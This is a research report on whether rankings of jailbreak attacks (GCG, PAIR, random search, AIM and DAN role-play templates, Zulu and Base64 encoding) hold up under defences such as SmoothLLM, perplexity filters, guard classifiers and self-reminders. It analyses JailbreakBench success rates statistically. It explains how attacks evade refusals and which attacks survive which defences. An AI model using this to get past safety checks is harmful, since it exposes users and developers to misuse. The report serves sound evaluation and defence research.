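# Whether rankings of jailbreak attacks on language models are stable across defences

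## Attacks, defences and the success rate that ranks them

A jailbreak attack is a way of wording or altering a request so that a language model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Chat models learn in training to turn down requests for things like phishing emails or malware, and the refusals mostly hold when someone asks plainly. They hold less well when the same request comes inside a story, in another language or with odd text attached. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, write the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful goal $G$, the attacker looks for a prompt $P$ for which

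$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\mathrm{True}$$

Here $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the response of the target model, which is the model under attack, including any safety training it has had. The judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether the response counts as a successful jailbreak. The definition does not restrict $P$, which may be fluent English, Zulu or a string of characters no person would type.

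Researchers rank attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. They do this partly because nobody can run every published attack on every model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks help researchers choose attacks for safety testing and check whether a defence reduces failures. Researchers also use rankings to support claims of progress. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes ASRs as routine evidence that one system is safer than another, that a mitigation worked or that a new attack is better than the old ones.

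Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, used such a ranking to choose attacks for a comparison of 15 defences. They first ran 19 attacks on six models with no added defence, and kept only five. They dropped all the attacks that ask the model to play a character, because on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 these did worse than the bare request. The main comparison therefore didn't test any defence against role-play attacks. Luo and Han acknowledge that attacks picked on undefended models may leave out some that do well against a particular defence. They accepted this limitation partly because 19 attacks and 15 defences make 285 pairings on every target model, even without combining defences. Their selection method is sound if attacks that look weak on an undefended model stay weak, relative to the others, once a defence is in place.

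### What the attacks change in the prompt

The best-known optimised attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix that looks like gibberish. An optimisation procedure finds this suffix using the model's gradients.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) use a second language model to revise the request based on the target's responses. TAP also discards unpromising versions before sending them. The resulting prompts read more or less like ordinary prose.

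Role-play templates are fixed texts used to get the model to act as a character without the usual rules, with a slot for the request. Many come from internet users. Common examples are AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), DAN ("Do Anything Now") and Developer Mode. The templates are long; in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured an average of about 383 tokens (word-pieces) for AIM prompts, compared with 15 for the plain questions.

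Translation and encoding attacks keep the meaning of the request but change its form, for instance into Zulu or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They depend on a model that can read the new form but whose safety training covers it poorly. In 2024 this meant that they worked well on only some models. Chu and colleagues found that Zulu prompts succeeded on more than 75% of requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but on 21% or fewer with each of six other models.

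The random-search attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, joins a hand-written template to a suffix that it improves by random trial and error. JailbreakBench lists it as "Prompt with RS", Chu and colleagues as "LAA", and Luo and Han as "Adaptive". The last name is easily confused with adaptive evaluation, which means testing a defence with attacks that were run against it or changed to suit it. The procedure also differs between studies. On Llama-2-7B, the attack's success rate was 90% in JailbreakBench in 2024 and 2% in Luo and Han's comparison. Both studies used the same 100 requests, but with different judges. The main reason for the gap is probably that Luo and Han took one ready-made template and suffix from the public code and ran no new search on the model.

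Some strong attacks fit none of these families. SequentialBreak, which buries the request in a series of other tasks, had the highest average success rate in Luo and Han's tests without defences, at 92.5% over six models. It had 36 tries per request, compared with five for the role-play templates, so the two averages should not be ranked together without some correction.

### The path of a request through a defended system

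A defended system is a target model with one or more added defences. Luo and Han divide the path from the model's training to the last check on its response into six stages, and test defences at the three stages where a developer can add something without retraining the model or accessing its weights. A request goes through input screening, input modification and then the model, and the response goes through output screening before the user gets it. A developer can omit any of the added stages, and most published tests add one defence at a time.

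Several of the defences below are guard classifiers, separate models that label a prompt or a response as harmful and block it.

| Stage | Defence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable; a windowed version checks short stretches |
| | Erase-and-Check | Deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains |
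| | Prompt Guard | Small classifier from Meta that labels prompts as malicious or harmless |
| | GPT-OSS-safeguard | Larger guard classifier from OpenAI |
| Input modification | Self-reminder | Adds text reminding the model to answer responsibly |
| | In-context defence | Adds examples of harmful requests and refusals |
| | RPO, DPP, PAT | Add an optimised string that makes refusal of harmful requests more likely |
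| | Paraphrasing | Has a model reword the prompt before the target model gets it |
| | SmoothLLM | Makes several randomly altered copies of the prompt and goes by the majority of the responses |
| | Synonym substitution | Swaps a small share of the words for synonyms |
| The model | Safety training | Makes the model itself refuse; part of the target model, so present in "undefended" tests too |
| Output screening | Llama Guard | Guard classifier from Meta that checks the exchange against a list of hazards |
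| | GuardReasoner, YuFeng-XGuard | Guard classifiers that reason about the exchange before labelling it |
| Input or output screening | WildGuard, OpenAI moderation | Guard classifiers that work on prompts or on responses |

This placement of the defences is approximate. SmoothLLM changes the prompt, but it also uses the model's responses to choose which one to return. Llama Guard can check either a prompt alone or a finished exchange, so a benchmark that runs it before the model is testing something different from one that runs it afterwards, when the classifier also has the response as input.

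An attack has to get through every stage that is present, so passing a filter is not enough for it to succeed. Chu and colleagues measure this step separately as the bypass rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that pass the defence, however the model then responds. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, their Zulu prompts had a bypass rate of 100%, rounded, but an ASR of 28%, averaged over eight models, because the models did not give a harmful answer to most of the requests. The ASR was also 28% without the filter.

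Adding a defensive stage can change the ranking of attacks. On an undefended model, an attack's score depends only on how the model handles the prompt. The extra stage tests a different property, such as how strange the text looks or whether the answer is recognisably harmful, and an attack that works well on the model alone may do badly on that test.

### The attack success rate

Take $n$ test requests $q_1,\dots,q_n$. For request $i$ the attack obtains responses $y_{i1}, y_{i2}$ and so on, up to $K$ of them, where $K$ is the attempt budget. The judge $J$ gives each response a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give,

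$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le K\,\big]$$

The bracket is worth 1 if at least one response to the request passes and 0 otherwise. If an attack gets a harmful answer to 80 of 100 requests, its ASR is 80%, whether each of the 80 took one try or twenty. The name is slightly misleading for this reason. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate is a fraction of goals met, and that nobody is counting the fraction of attack attempts that worked. (Some papers do average over attempts instead, which gives a different number.)

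An ASR belongs to an attack only in combination with five other things.

An attack's success rate depends first on the requests used to test it. Chu and colleagues put their 160 questions to eight models without any attack, and the plain questions still had a success rate of 6% in the category of hate and harassment and 94% in the category about disclosing the use of AI. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed these questions and found many that no sensible policy would forbid, including one asking how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. A list with many such questions raises every attack's score and narrows the differences between them.

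The target model matters at least as much. In the 2024 JailbreakBench results, the AIM template scored 90% on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, and 0% on Llama-2. On newer systems, the differences between attacks can nearly disappear. Luo and Han left the most advanced proprietary models out of their study partly because the attacks' success rates on them were close to zero in pilot runs.

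Chouldechova and colleagues treat the defence as part of the target system, along with settings such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature. That makes sense for comparing products. This report compares attacks as the defence varies, so it is better to keep the model and the added defence separate. Otherwise there is no undefended score to compare with.

A judge that only matches refusal phrases will count a response that neither refuses nor helps as a success, and some attacks produce many more of these responses than others. A larger attempt budget gives an attack more chances to succeed, but attacks differ in how much they gain from it.

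### What it means for a ranking to survive

Write $s_0(A)$ for the ASR of attack $A$ on the undefended model and $s_D(A)$ for its ASR once defence $D$ is in place. Keep the requests, the target model, the judge and the attempt budget the same in both. If

$$s_0(A)>s_0(B),$$

is it also true that

$$s_D(A)>s_D(B)\,?$$

Whether a defence works is a separate question from whether it preserves the ranking of attacks. Suppose attack $A$ scores 80% and attack $B$ 60% with no defence (the numbers are invented). One defence cuts both rates by three quarters, to 20% and 15%, so the system is much safer and $A$ is still ahead. Another defence leaves $A$ with 10% and $B$ with 50%. The average still falls, from 70% to 30%, but anyone who tested the system with $A$ alone, because it was the stronger attack without a defence, would put the remaining risk at a fifth of what $B$ can achieve.

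In general, $A$ keeps its lead as long as the defence does not cut its success rate disproportionately. With these starting scores, the fraction of $A$'s successes that survive must be more than three quarters of the fraction for $B$. A severe defence can easily preserve the lead if similar fractions of both attacks' successes survive. Even a weak defence can erase the lead if the attacks started only a point or two apart, which is one or two requests on a list of 100.

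Papers on defences usually report the fall and leave the order in the background. Luo and Han, for example, score a defence by its average percentage reduction over the five attacks they kept:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{s_0(a)-s_D(a)}{s_0(a)}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks. Prompt Guard gets 54.0% on this measure. That figure would come out if every attack lost a little over half its successes, in which case the order would stand. It would also come out if two attacks vanished, a third lost most of its successes and the remaining two went through untouched, which could turn the list upside down. For someone deciding whether to install Prompt Guard the average is useful. It cannot tell a tester which attack to run against the system afterwards.

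Zhou and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* that the attacks strongest before a defence do not necessarily remain the strongest after it. It is harder to say how often this happens and with which defences, partly because "the same attack" can mean two things. A tester can take the prompts that $A$ found against the undefended model and send them to the defended one, or can let $A$ search afresh with the defence in place, and the two procedures may well rank different attacks first.

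With more than two attacks, the question applies to each pair. Luo and Han's 19 attacks make 171 pairs, some with a wide gap between the two scores and some with almost none. A rank correlation usually summarises them in one figure, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree.

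## Measuring whether a ranking holds, with a worked example

The 2024 JailbreakBench results are small enough to work through by hand, so I use them here to show what a rank correlation measures. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on the same 100 requests with no added defence, then sent the prompts they had found to the same models behind five defences. The models (Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are old, and the rates are no guide to current systems. Luo and Han list larger grids of attacks and defences that other groups have published since, including one with 19 attacks and 9 defences. But the JailbreakBench data are public, and a reader can easily check every calculation below.

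These are the success rates on Vicuna, in per cent. Word removal is a defence that deletes anything not found in an English dictionary.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | Synonym substitution | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 90 | 73 | 90 | 1 | 17 | 89 |
| Random search | 89 | 68 | 88 | 24 | 2 | 91 |
| GCG | 80 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
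| PAIR | 69 | 55 | 69 | 0 | 22 | 61 |

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of attacks is concordant if the same attack is ahead in both rankings, and discordant if the lead changes hands. With $n$ attacks, $n_c$ concordant pairs and $n_d$ discordant ones,

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the other backwards.

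Four attacks make six pairs. With no defence, the order on Vicuna is AIM, random search, GCG, PAIR. With SmoothLLM it is AIM, random search, PAIR, GCG. Only GCG and PAIR change places, so five pairs agree, one disagrees and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With Erase-and-Check the order is random search, GCG, AIM, PAIR. AIM drops behind random search and GCG while the other four pairs keep their order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

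The same calculation works for two defended systems. Between SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is 0. Using the ranking of the four attacks against Vicuna with SmoothLLM to predict the order of each pair with Erase-and-Check would therefore be no more accurate than tossing a coin.

When no scores tie, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.33 means that about a third of pairs changed order. *RankShift* (2026), a study of how benchmark choices reorder document-parsing models, reports this reversal rate alongside tau. In one set of comparisons, the mean tau was about 0.33 and the mean reversal rate was 31.7%.

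Ties need a correction. A pair with equal scores in either ranking is neither concordant nor discordant, but the simple formula still counts it in the denominator. On Llama-2, for example, PAIR and AIM both scored 0% with no defence and 0% with the perplexity filter, and random search and GCG came first and second both times. The two orders are identical, yet the formula gives 5/6. The usual remedy is tau-b, which *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes as better suited to rankings with ties. It divides by the pairs that each ranking manages to separate:

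$$\tau_b=\frac{n_c-n_d}{\sqrt{u\,v}}$$

where $u$ is the number of pairs with different scores in the first ranking and $v$ the number with different scores in the second. For the Llama-2 example this is $5/\sqrt{5\times5}$, which is 1. If every attack has the same score in one of the rankings, the denominator is zero and tau-b has no value at all.

### Spearman's correlation and the leading attack

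Spearman's correlation uses the number of places each attack moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between attack $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here are both correlations between the defended and undefended rankings for Vicuna, along with the attack that ranks first. Without a defence, AIM ranks first.

| Defence | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Leading attack |
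|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 0.67 | 0.8 | AIM |
| Perplexity filter | 0.67 | 0.8 | AIM |
| Erase-and-Check | 0.33 | 0.4 | Random search |
| Synonym substitution | −0.33 | −0.4 | PAIR |
| Word removal | 0.33 | 0.6 | Random search |

Erase-and-Check and word removal have the same tau but different values of rho. Word removal shifts every attack by one place, while Erase-and-Check moves AIM from first to third. Rho squares the changes in rank, so that larger move counts for more. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares rankings of language models on native and translated tests, prefers tau-b partly because it is less sensitive to large displacements. That choice is reasonable for general-purpose models but less clearly so for jailbreaks, since a tester may particularly want to notice an attack that falls from first to last.

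Neither correlation accounts for the size of the gaps. GCG's success rate fell from 80% to 4% with SmoothLLM, but its rank dropped only from third to fourth. AIM and random search swapped places under word removal because a one-request lead became a two-request deficit, and tau counts this as a full reversal.

Both correlations also give the bottom of the list the same weight as the top. Top-one agreement is the crudest way to address this, since it records only whether the same attack comes first. It suits a tester who can run only one attack. On Vicuna, the same attack comes first under SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter, but not under the other three defences. The change under word removal depends on those two requests, whereas under Erase-and-Check the former leader succeeded on only one request out of 100. Top-one agreement can't distinguish these cases, and it gives no information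 about the other three attacks.

Some measures fall in between. *Gold vs. Translation* counts how many models appear in the top three, or the top five, of both lists. In one of its comparisons, the strongest models kept their order, but frequent swaps among those in the middle lowered the overall correlation, so a low tau doesn't necessarily mean that the top models have changed. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) and *Weighting by Tying* (2023) discuss correlations that give swaps near the top more weight than swaps near the bottom, but someone has to choose the weights. With only four attacks, printing the whole order is simpler.

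### When one attack overtakes another

Write $r_A$ for attack $A$'s undefended success rate, which the previous section called $s_0(A)$, and $s_A$ for its survival share, meaning its rate with the defence divided by its rate without. The rate with the defence is then $r_As_A$. Suppose $A$ leads at first, so $r_A>r_B$. Attack $B$ overtakes it when

$$r_Bs_B>r_As_A\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{s_B}{s_A}>\frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

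as long as $s_A$ is not zero. On the right is $A$'s original lead, as a ratio. On the left is how much better $B$ holds up under the defence.

If a defence cuts every attack's success rate by the same factor, the left side is 1 and no two attacks can swap places, as in the earlier invented example where a defence cut both rates by three quarters.

The survival shares on Vicuna are mostly very unequal:

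| Attack | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | Synonym substitution | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Random search | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| GCG | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| PAIR | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

SmoothLLM, which tests altered copies of the prompt, leaves AIM, random search and PAIR with between 76% and 81% of their original success rates. This is close to a uniform cut, so their order stays the same. GCG keeps only 5% of its original rate. That rate was 1.16 times PAIR's (80/69), so PAIR would overtake GCG if it kept a share more than 1.16 times as large. The share it kept was about 16 times as large. The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, also moves PAIR ahead of GCG, but it leaves every attack except GCG almost unaffected.

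The condition also implies that the strongest attacks are the easiest to reorder. Because no rate can exceed 100%, an attack that scores 80% can trail another by a ratio of at most 1.25. On undefended Vicuna the largest ratio, AIM's over PAIR, is only 1.30. The leading attacks on a weakly protected model tend to have high scores like these. On GPT-4, where random search scored 78% and PAIR 34%, the ratio is 2.3, so a defence has to treat the two attacks much more unequally to reverse their order.

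Unequal cuts also appear with a defence newer than those of 2024. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests it by attack family, using scores that run up to 10 instead of success rates. The median score fell in 21 of 23 conditions. A cipher attack fell from 9 to 2 and a citation attack from 9 to 3, but random search fell only from 10 to 8. Random search was already among the strongest attacks, so its lead grew. Unequal cuts of this kind widen the gaps in a ranking without changing which attack leads. *AlcaTRAz* also notes that an average over families depends on both the quality of the defence and the composition of the benchmark.

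A survival share compares two success rates and does not track individual requests. Random search went from 89 successes to 91 on Vicuna under word removal, so at least two requests that had failed without the defence succeeded with it. The share also becomes erratic when the undefended rate is small. On GPT-4, GCG had 4 successes without a defence and 15 with synonym substitution, a survival share of 3.75. If an attack has no successes without a defence, the share is undefined.

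### The other target models and the floor effect

The rest of the JailbreakBench grid, again in per cent, looks quite different from the Vicuna results.

| Model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | Synonym substitution | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: random search | 78 | 56 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4: PAIR | 34 | 19 | 30 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
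| GPT-4: GCG | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| GPT-4: AIM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5: random search | 93 | 4 | 61 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5: PAIR | 71 | 5 | 17 | 2 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5: GCG | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5: AIM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2: random search | 90 | 0 | 73 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2: GCG | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2: PAIR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
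| Llama-2: AIM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether first place is stable on GPT-4 depends on which defences are included. Random search leads with no defence and with each of the three defences in the benchmark's main results: SmoothLLM, the perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check. Chao and colleagues put the other two defences in an appendix, and with one of them, synonym substitution, random search drops to 5%, behind PAIR at 24% and GCG at 15%.

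AIM, which ranked first on Vicuna, never succeeded on the other three models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular. They note that GCG's success on the GPT models fell to about 5% after they released the prompts, probably also because of patches. Such patches can distort any before-and-after comparison on a hosted model. If the 47% for GCG on undefended GPT-3.5 was measured before a patch and the defended figures after it, the patch caused some of the apparent effect of the defences.

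Llama-2 shows the floor effect, the loss of a usable ranking when nearly all attacks score close to zero. With SmoothLLM or synonym substitution, all four attacks score 0%, so there is no order to compare and tau-b is undefined. Word removal is in a way worse, because it gives a tau-b of −0.52 that depends on a single response. The judge counted one PAIR response as a success and none from the other three attacks. Without that response, tau-b would be undefined here too.

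A defence that cuts every attack's success rate by the same factor can also leave the rates too close to zero to rank reliably. If a defence divided all four Vicuna rates by 100, the true rates would be 0.90%, 0.89%, 0.80% and 0.69%, in the original order. In a test with 100 requests, most attacks would succeed once or not at all, and the measured order would be close to random. A low rank correlation on a strongly defended system may therefore mean only that the test had too few requests.

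### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. On that view a measured success rate $p$ from $n$ requests has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a 90% success rate on 100 requests, the standard error is 3 points, and the usual 95% interval extends about 6 points in each direction. AIM's lead over random search on undefended Vicuna is 1 point. That lead is unreliable even for these 100 requests alone, since Chao and colleagues saw differences of up to 1 to 3 points between running models such as Vicuna locally and through a hosting service.

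The formula fails for an attack with no successes because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions the standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still works near 0 and 1. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences that act on the input, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason. For 0 successes in 100 the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%, and for 3 in 100 it runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. So the 3% for GCG and the 0% for PAIR on undefended Llama-2 don't establish which attack ranks higher.

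To compare two attacks, we need the standard error of the difference between them. If the two sets of results were independent, this would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. GCG's 11-point lead over PAIR on undefended Vicuna would then have a standard error of 6.1 points, so the lead would be too small to rule out a tie.

But the attacks were tested on the same requests, so they can be compared with a paired test, which counts only the requests where one attack succeeded and the other failed. GCG's lead over PAIR could come from 11 requests where only GCG succeeded and none where only PAIR did. A difference that one-sided would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The same lead could also come from 31 requests where only GCG succeeded and 20 where only PAIR did, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The published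 success rates fit both cases, but JailbreakBench stores the individual prompts, responses and verdicts, so anyone can check which is closer to the truth. No arrangement of the individual results could make the one-request lead between AIM and random search convincing.

Miller expects pairing to help in most comparisons, since questions that are hard for one system are usually hard for others. This may be less true of attacks that rely on very different features of the prompt. The benefit also varies from pair to pair, which is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) warns that one error bar per entry generally can't settle the comparisons on a leaderboard.

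The 100 requests, however, come in ten categories of ten, from malware to disinformation, and an attack may do well or badly across a whole category. Related requests provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller describes a reading test with several questions on each passage, where accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. A tester who wants to generalise to other kinds of misuse should expect wider intervals than the simple formula gives.

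### Intervals for ranks

The most direct way to put an interval on a rank is to resample the requests. The evaluator draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn request keeps all its results, for every attack, with and without the defence. The evaluator then recomputes the rates, the two orders and tau, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of an attack's places across the resamples is an interval for its rank, and the spread of tau values shows how precisely the test has measured agreement between the two orders. If AIM's and random search's successes on Vicuna were unrelated across requests, random search would rank above AIM in more than a third of the resamples.

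These intervals are approximate. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) found that when rank intervals are long, standard resampling gets their order of magnitude right but not their exact length. Long intervals are common. In an example from *csranks* (2024), a software package for inference about ranks, the United Kingdom ranks 13th among countries by mathematics score, with a 95% confidence set from 7th to 23rd.

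That set is for one country considered alone. A statement about the whole list needs wider sets, so that all of them are correct together with 95% confidence. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that such sets also identify which entries could be the best. A rough version for undefended Vicuna treats the results as independent and requires a gap of 2.64 standard errors in each of the six comparisons, which allows for making six at once. The only clear differences are then that AIM and random search are each ahead of PAIR. AIM and random search could each rank anywhere from first to third, and GCG could rank anywhere from first to fourth. PAIR is third or fourth, so any of the other three attacks might be the best.

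With SmoothLLM in place, GCG almost certainly ranks last. Without the paired results, it is less certain that GCG was ahead of PAIR before the defence was added. Reversals are generally hard to establish because the order has to be clear both before and after. It is much easier to show that a defence affects two attacks unequally. GCG fell from 80% to 4% while PAIR fell from 69% to 55%, and the difference between those drops is far outside sampling error.

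Testing attacks on more requests narrows the confidence intervals around their success rates, but slowly. *GuidedBench* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark with 200 requests, reports an average 95% interval 6.21 points wide and argues that this is enough because gaps between attacks typically exceed 10 points. That average probably makes the results look more precise than they are. With a yes-or-no verdict, a success rate of 50% on 200 requests has an interval about 14 points wide, so many of the rates behind the average must have been close to 0 or 100%. The typical gap also doesn't show whether attacks next to each other in the ranking can be reliably separated.

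### How much agreement to expect

Four attacks can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match the undefended one perfectly one time in 24. It would have the same top attack one time in four, and a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. The 0.67 for SmoothLLM on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that the undefended ranking predicts the ranking under that defence.

A low tau can also mislead, because sampling noise keeps it below 1 even if the defence has no effect on the order. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks measure, estimates this ceiling by drawing smaller samples from a test and comparing each sample's ranking with the full test's ranking. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) does something similar for a test of 899 questions. With half the questions, the average tau for its top ten models was 0.89, and the leader kept first place in 94% of the samples.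 The test still could not separate models less than about 2 points apart. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so the equivalent gap for 100 requests would be around 6 points. A study of defences could calculate the ceiling the same way from the undefended results, then compare each defence's tau with it instead of with 1.

*RankShift* resamples the ranked models instead of the questions to measure how much tau depends on which models are in the list. With 16 models, one average tau of 0.475 had an interval from 0.279 to 0.646. This method isn't worth trying with only four attacks.

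Still, the JailbreakBench grid contains one reversal that is hard to attribute to noise. Random search beat PAIR by 89% to 69% on undefended Vicuna, but lost by 2% to 22% when synonym substitution was used as a defence. With the same defence, its lead of 93% to 71% on GPT-3.5 became a deficit of 5% to 21%, and its lead of 78% to 34% on GPT-4 became a deficit of 5% to 24%. Each of these six gaps is more than three standard errors, even without pairing. The grid has 120 chances for a reversal (six pairs, five defences and four models), so one striking case would prove little, but the same two attacks changed places under the same defence on three models. The worry about patches applies to the GPT results, but Vicuna's weights are public and fixed, so its reversal can only come from the defence.

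## Safety reminders and paraphrasing

Synonym substitution, the defence behind that reversal, alters the user's words, while other defences keep them and add text around them. The simplest of these is the self-reminder, which Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*.

### The self-reminder

The defence adds a few lines of plain English before and after the user's prompt, leaving any jailbreak in it unchanged. The text before the prompt begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content", followed by an instruction to answer the query responsibly. The text after the prompt repeats the warning.

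Xie and colleagues expected this to work because many jailbreaks of the time told ChatGPT that it was now in some "mode" without rules. If text in the prompt can put a model into such a mode, they argued, then text outside the user's prompt might keep it in a responsible one. They compare this to the reminders people use to control their own behaviour, but the argument depends only on the model following instructions and having already learned to refuse.

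The researchers took 76 jailbreak prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat, set aside two that needed manual work, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. They paired each prompt with each of ten requests, five for misinformation and five for things like phishing emails, and ran all 580 combinations five times on each model. They used two automatic checks to judge the responses, and a person settled the cases where the results differed.

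| Target model | No defence | Self-reminder | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% | 0.23 |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% | 0.35 |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% | 0.80 |

Vicuna, the outlier, is the model with the least safety training. The reminder probably strengthens a tendency to refuse that the model must already have.

These averages are little help in ranking different kinds of attack, because 57 of the 58 prompts ask the model to adopt a persona, and none uses a gibberish suffix or an encoded request. The selection also removed 16 prompts that looked weak on undefended ChatGPT, so we don't know whether any of them would have done relatively well against the reminder. The persona prompts that remained most effective against the reminder gave very detailed instructions for a specific goal, or told the model not to add warnings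 or mention being a responsible AI. The second feature makes sense, since such a prompt directly contradicts the reminder.

The paper's one comparison by attack type comes from a separate test, in which the attacker tries to get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses from the Enron company archive. For addresses at Enron's own domain, the success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Survival share |
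|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Persona prompt | 62.6% | 21.0% | 0.34 |
| Persona prompt with a faked agreement by the model | 93.2% | 80.0% | 0.86 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the ratio of the strongest attack's rate to the persona prompt's grew from 1.5 to 3.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the faked agreement weakens the reminder. The pattern was almost the same for addresses outside the Enron domain. A reminder can therefore affect two closely related persona attacks very differently, and here the less affected one happened to be the one already ahead.

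Reminders worked best when placed on both sides of the prompt, and better in front of it than behind it. They had little effect on scores for standard language tasks; the largest drop was about four points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"* shows that ChatGPT still answered borderline questions, such as how to buy a gun in California, but more cautiously and with more mention of its responsibilities.

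### Refusal examples and optimised strings

A reminder tells the model what it should do, while the in-context defence gives it examples of refusals to imitate.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces RPO, an algorithm that searches for a string of 20 tokens to place after the user's prompt. For each harmful request, RPO picks the jailbreak that currently works best against the string. It then changes tokens in the string to make a refusal more likely, and alternates between these two steps. The method is essentially GCG used for defence, and the resulting string is usually as unreadable as GCG's.

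RPO's algorithm ran against a single model, Llama-2-7B, and picks from three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and hand-written templates. A ranking with RPO in place might therefore disadvantage those three attacks relative to any attack outside the tuning set.

Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), from Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, also goes after the prompt, but it consists of readable sentences. A genetic algorithm rewrites candidate patches and keeps those with the highest score

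$$S(d)=\alpha\log P(\text{refusal}\mid \text{harmful request}+d)+\beta\log P(\text{helpful answer}\mid \text{ordinary request}+d)$$

where $d$ is the patch and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between safety and usefulness. The harmful requests were 100 plain ones from AdvBench, a standard list, paired with Llama-2's own refusals. No jailbreak prompts went into the tuning, so DPP has no built-in bias against particular attacks of the kind RPO might have.

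Xiong and colleagues tested both strings on Llama-2-7B, along with the self-reminder and goal prioritisation, which adds text telling the model to put safety before helpfulness. Their attacks included the in-context attack, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve hand-written templates. All figures are success rates in per cent.

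| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | RPO | Goal prioritisation | DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | 99 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In-context attack | 69 | 29 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 64 | 0 | 28 | 52 | 10 |
| GCG | 55 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| TAP | 12 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| PAIR | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

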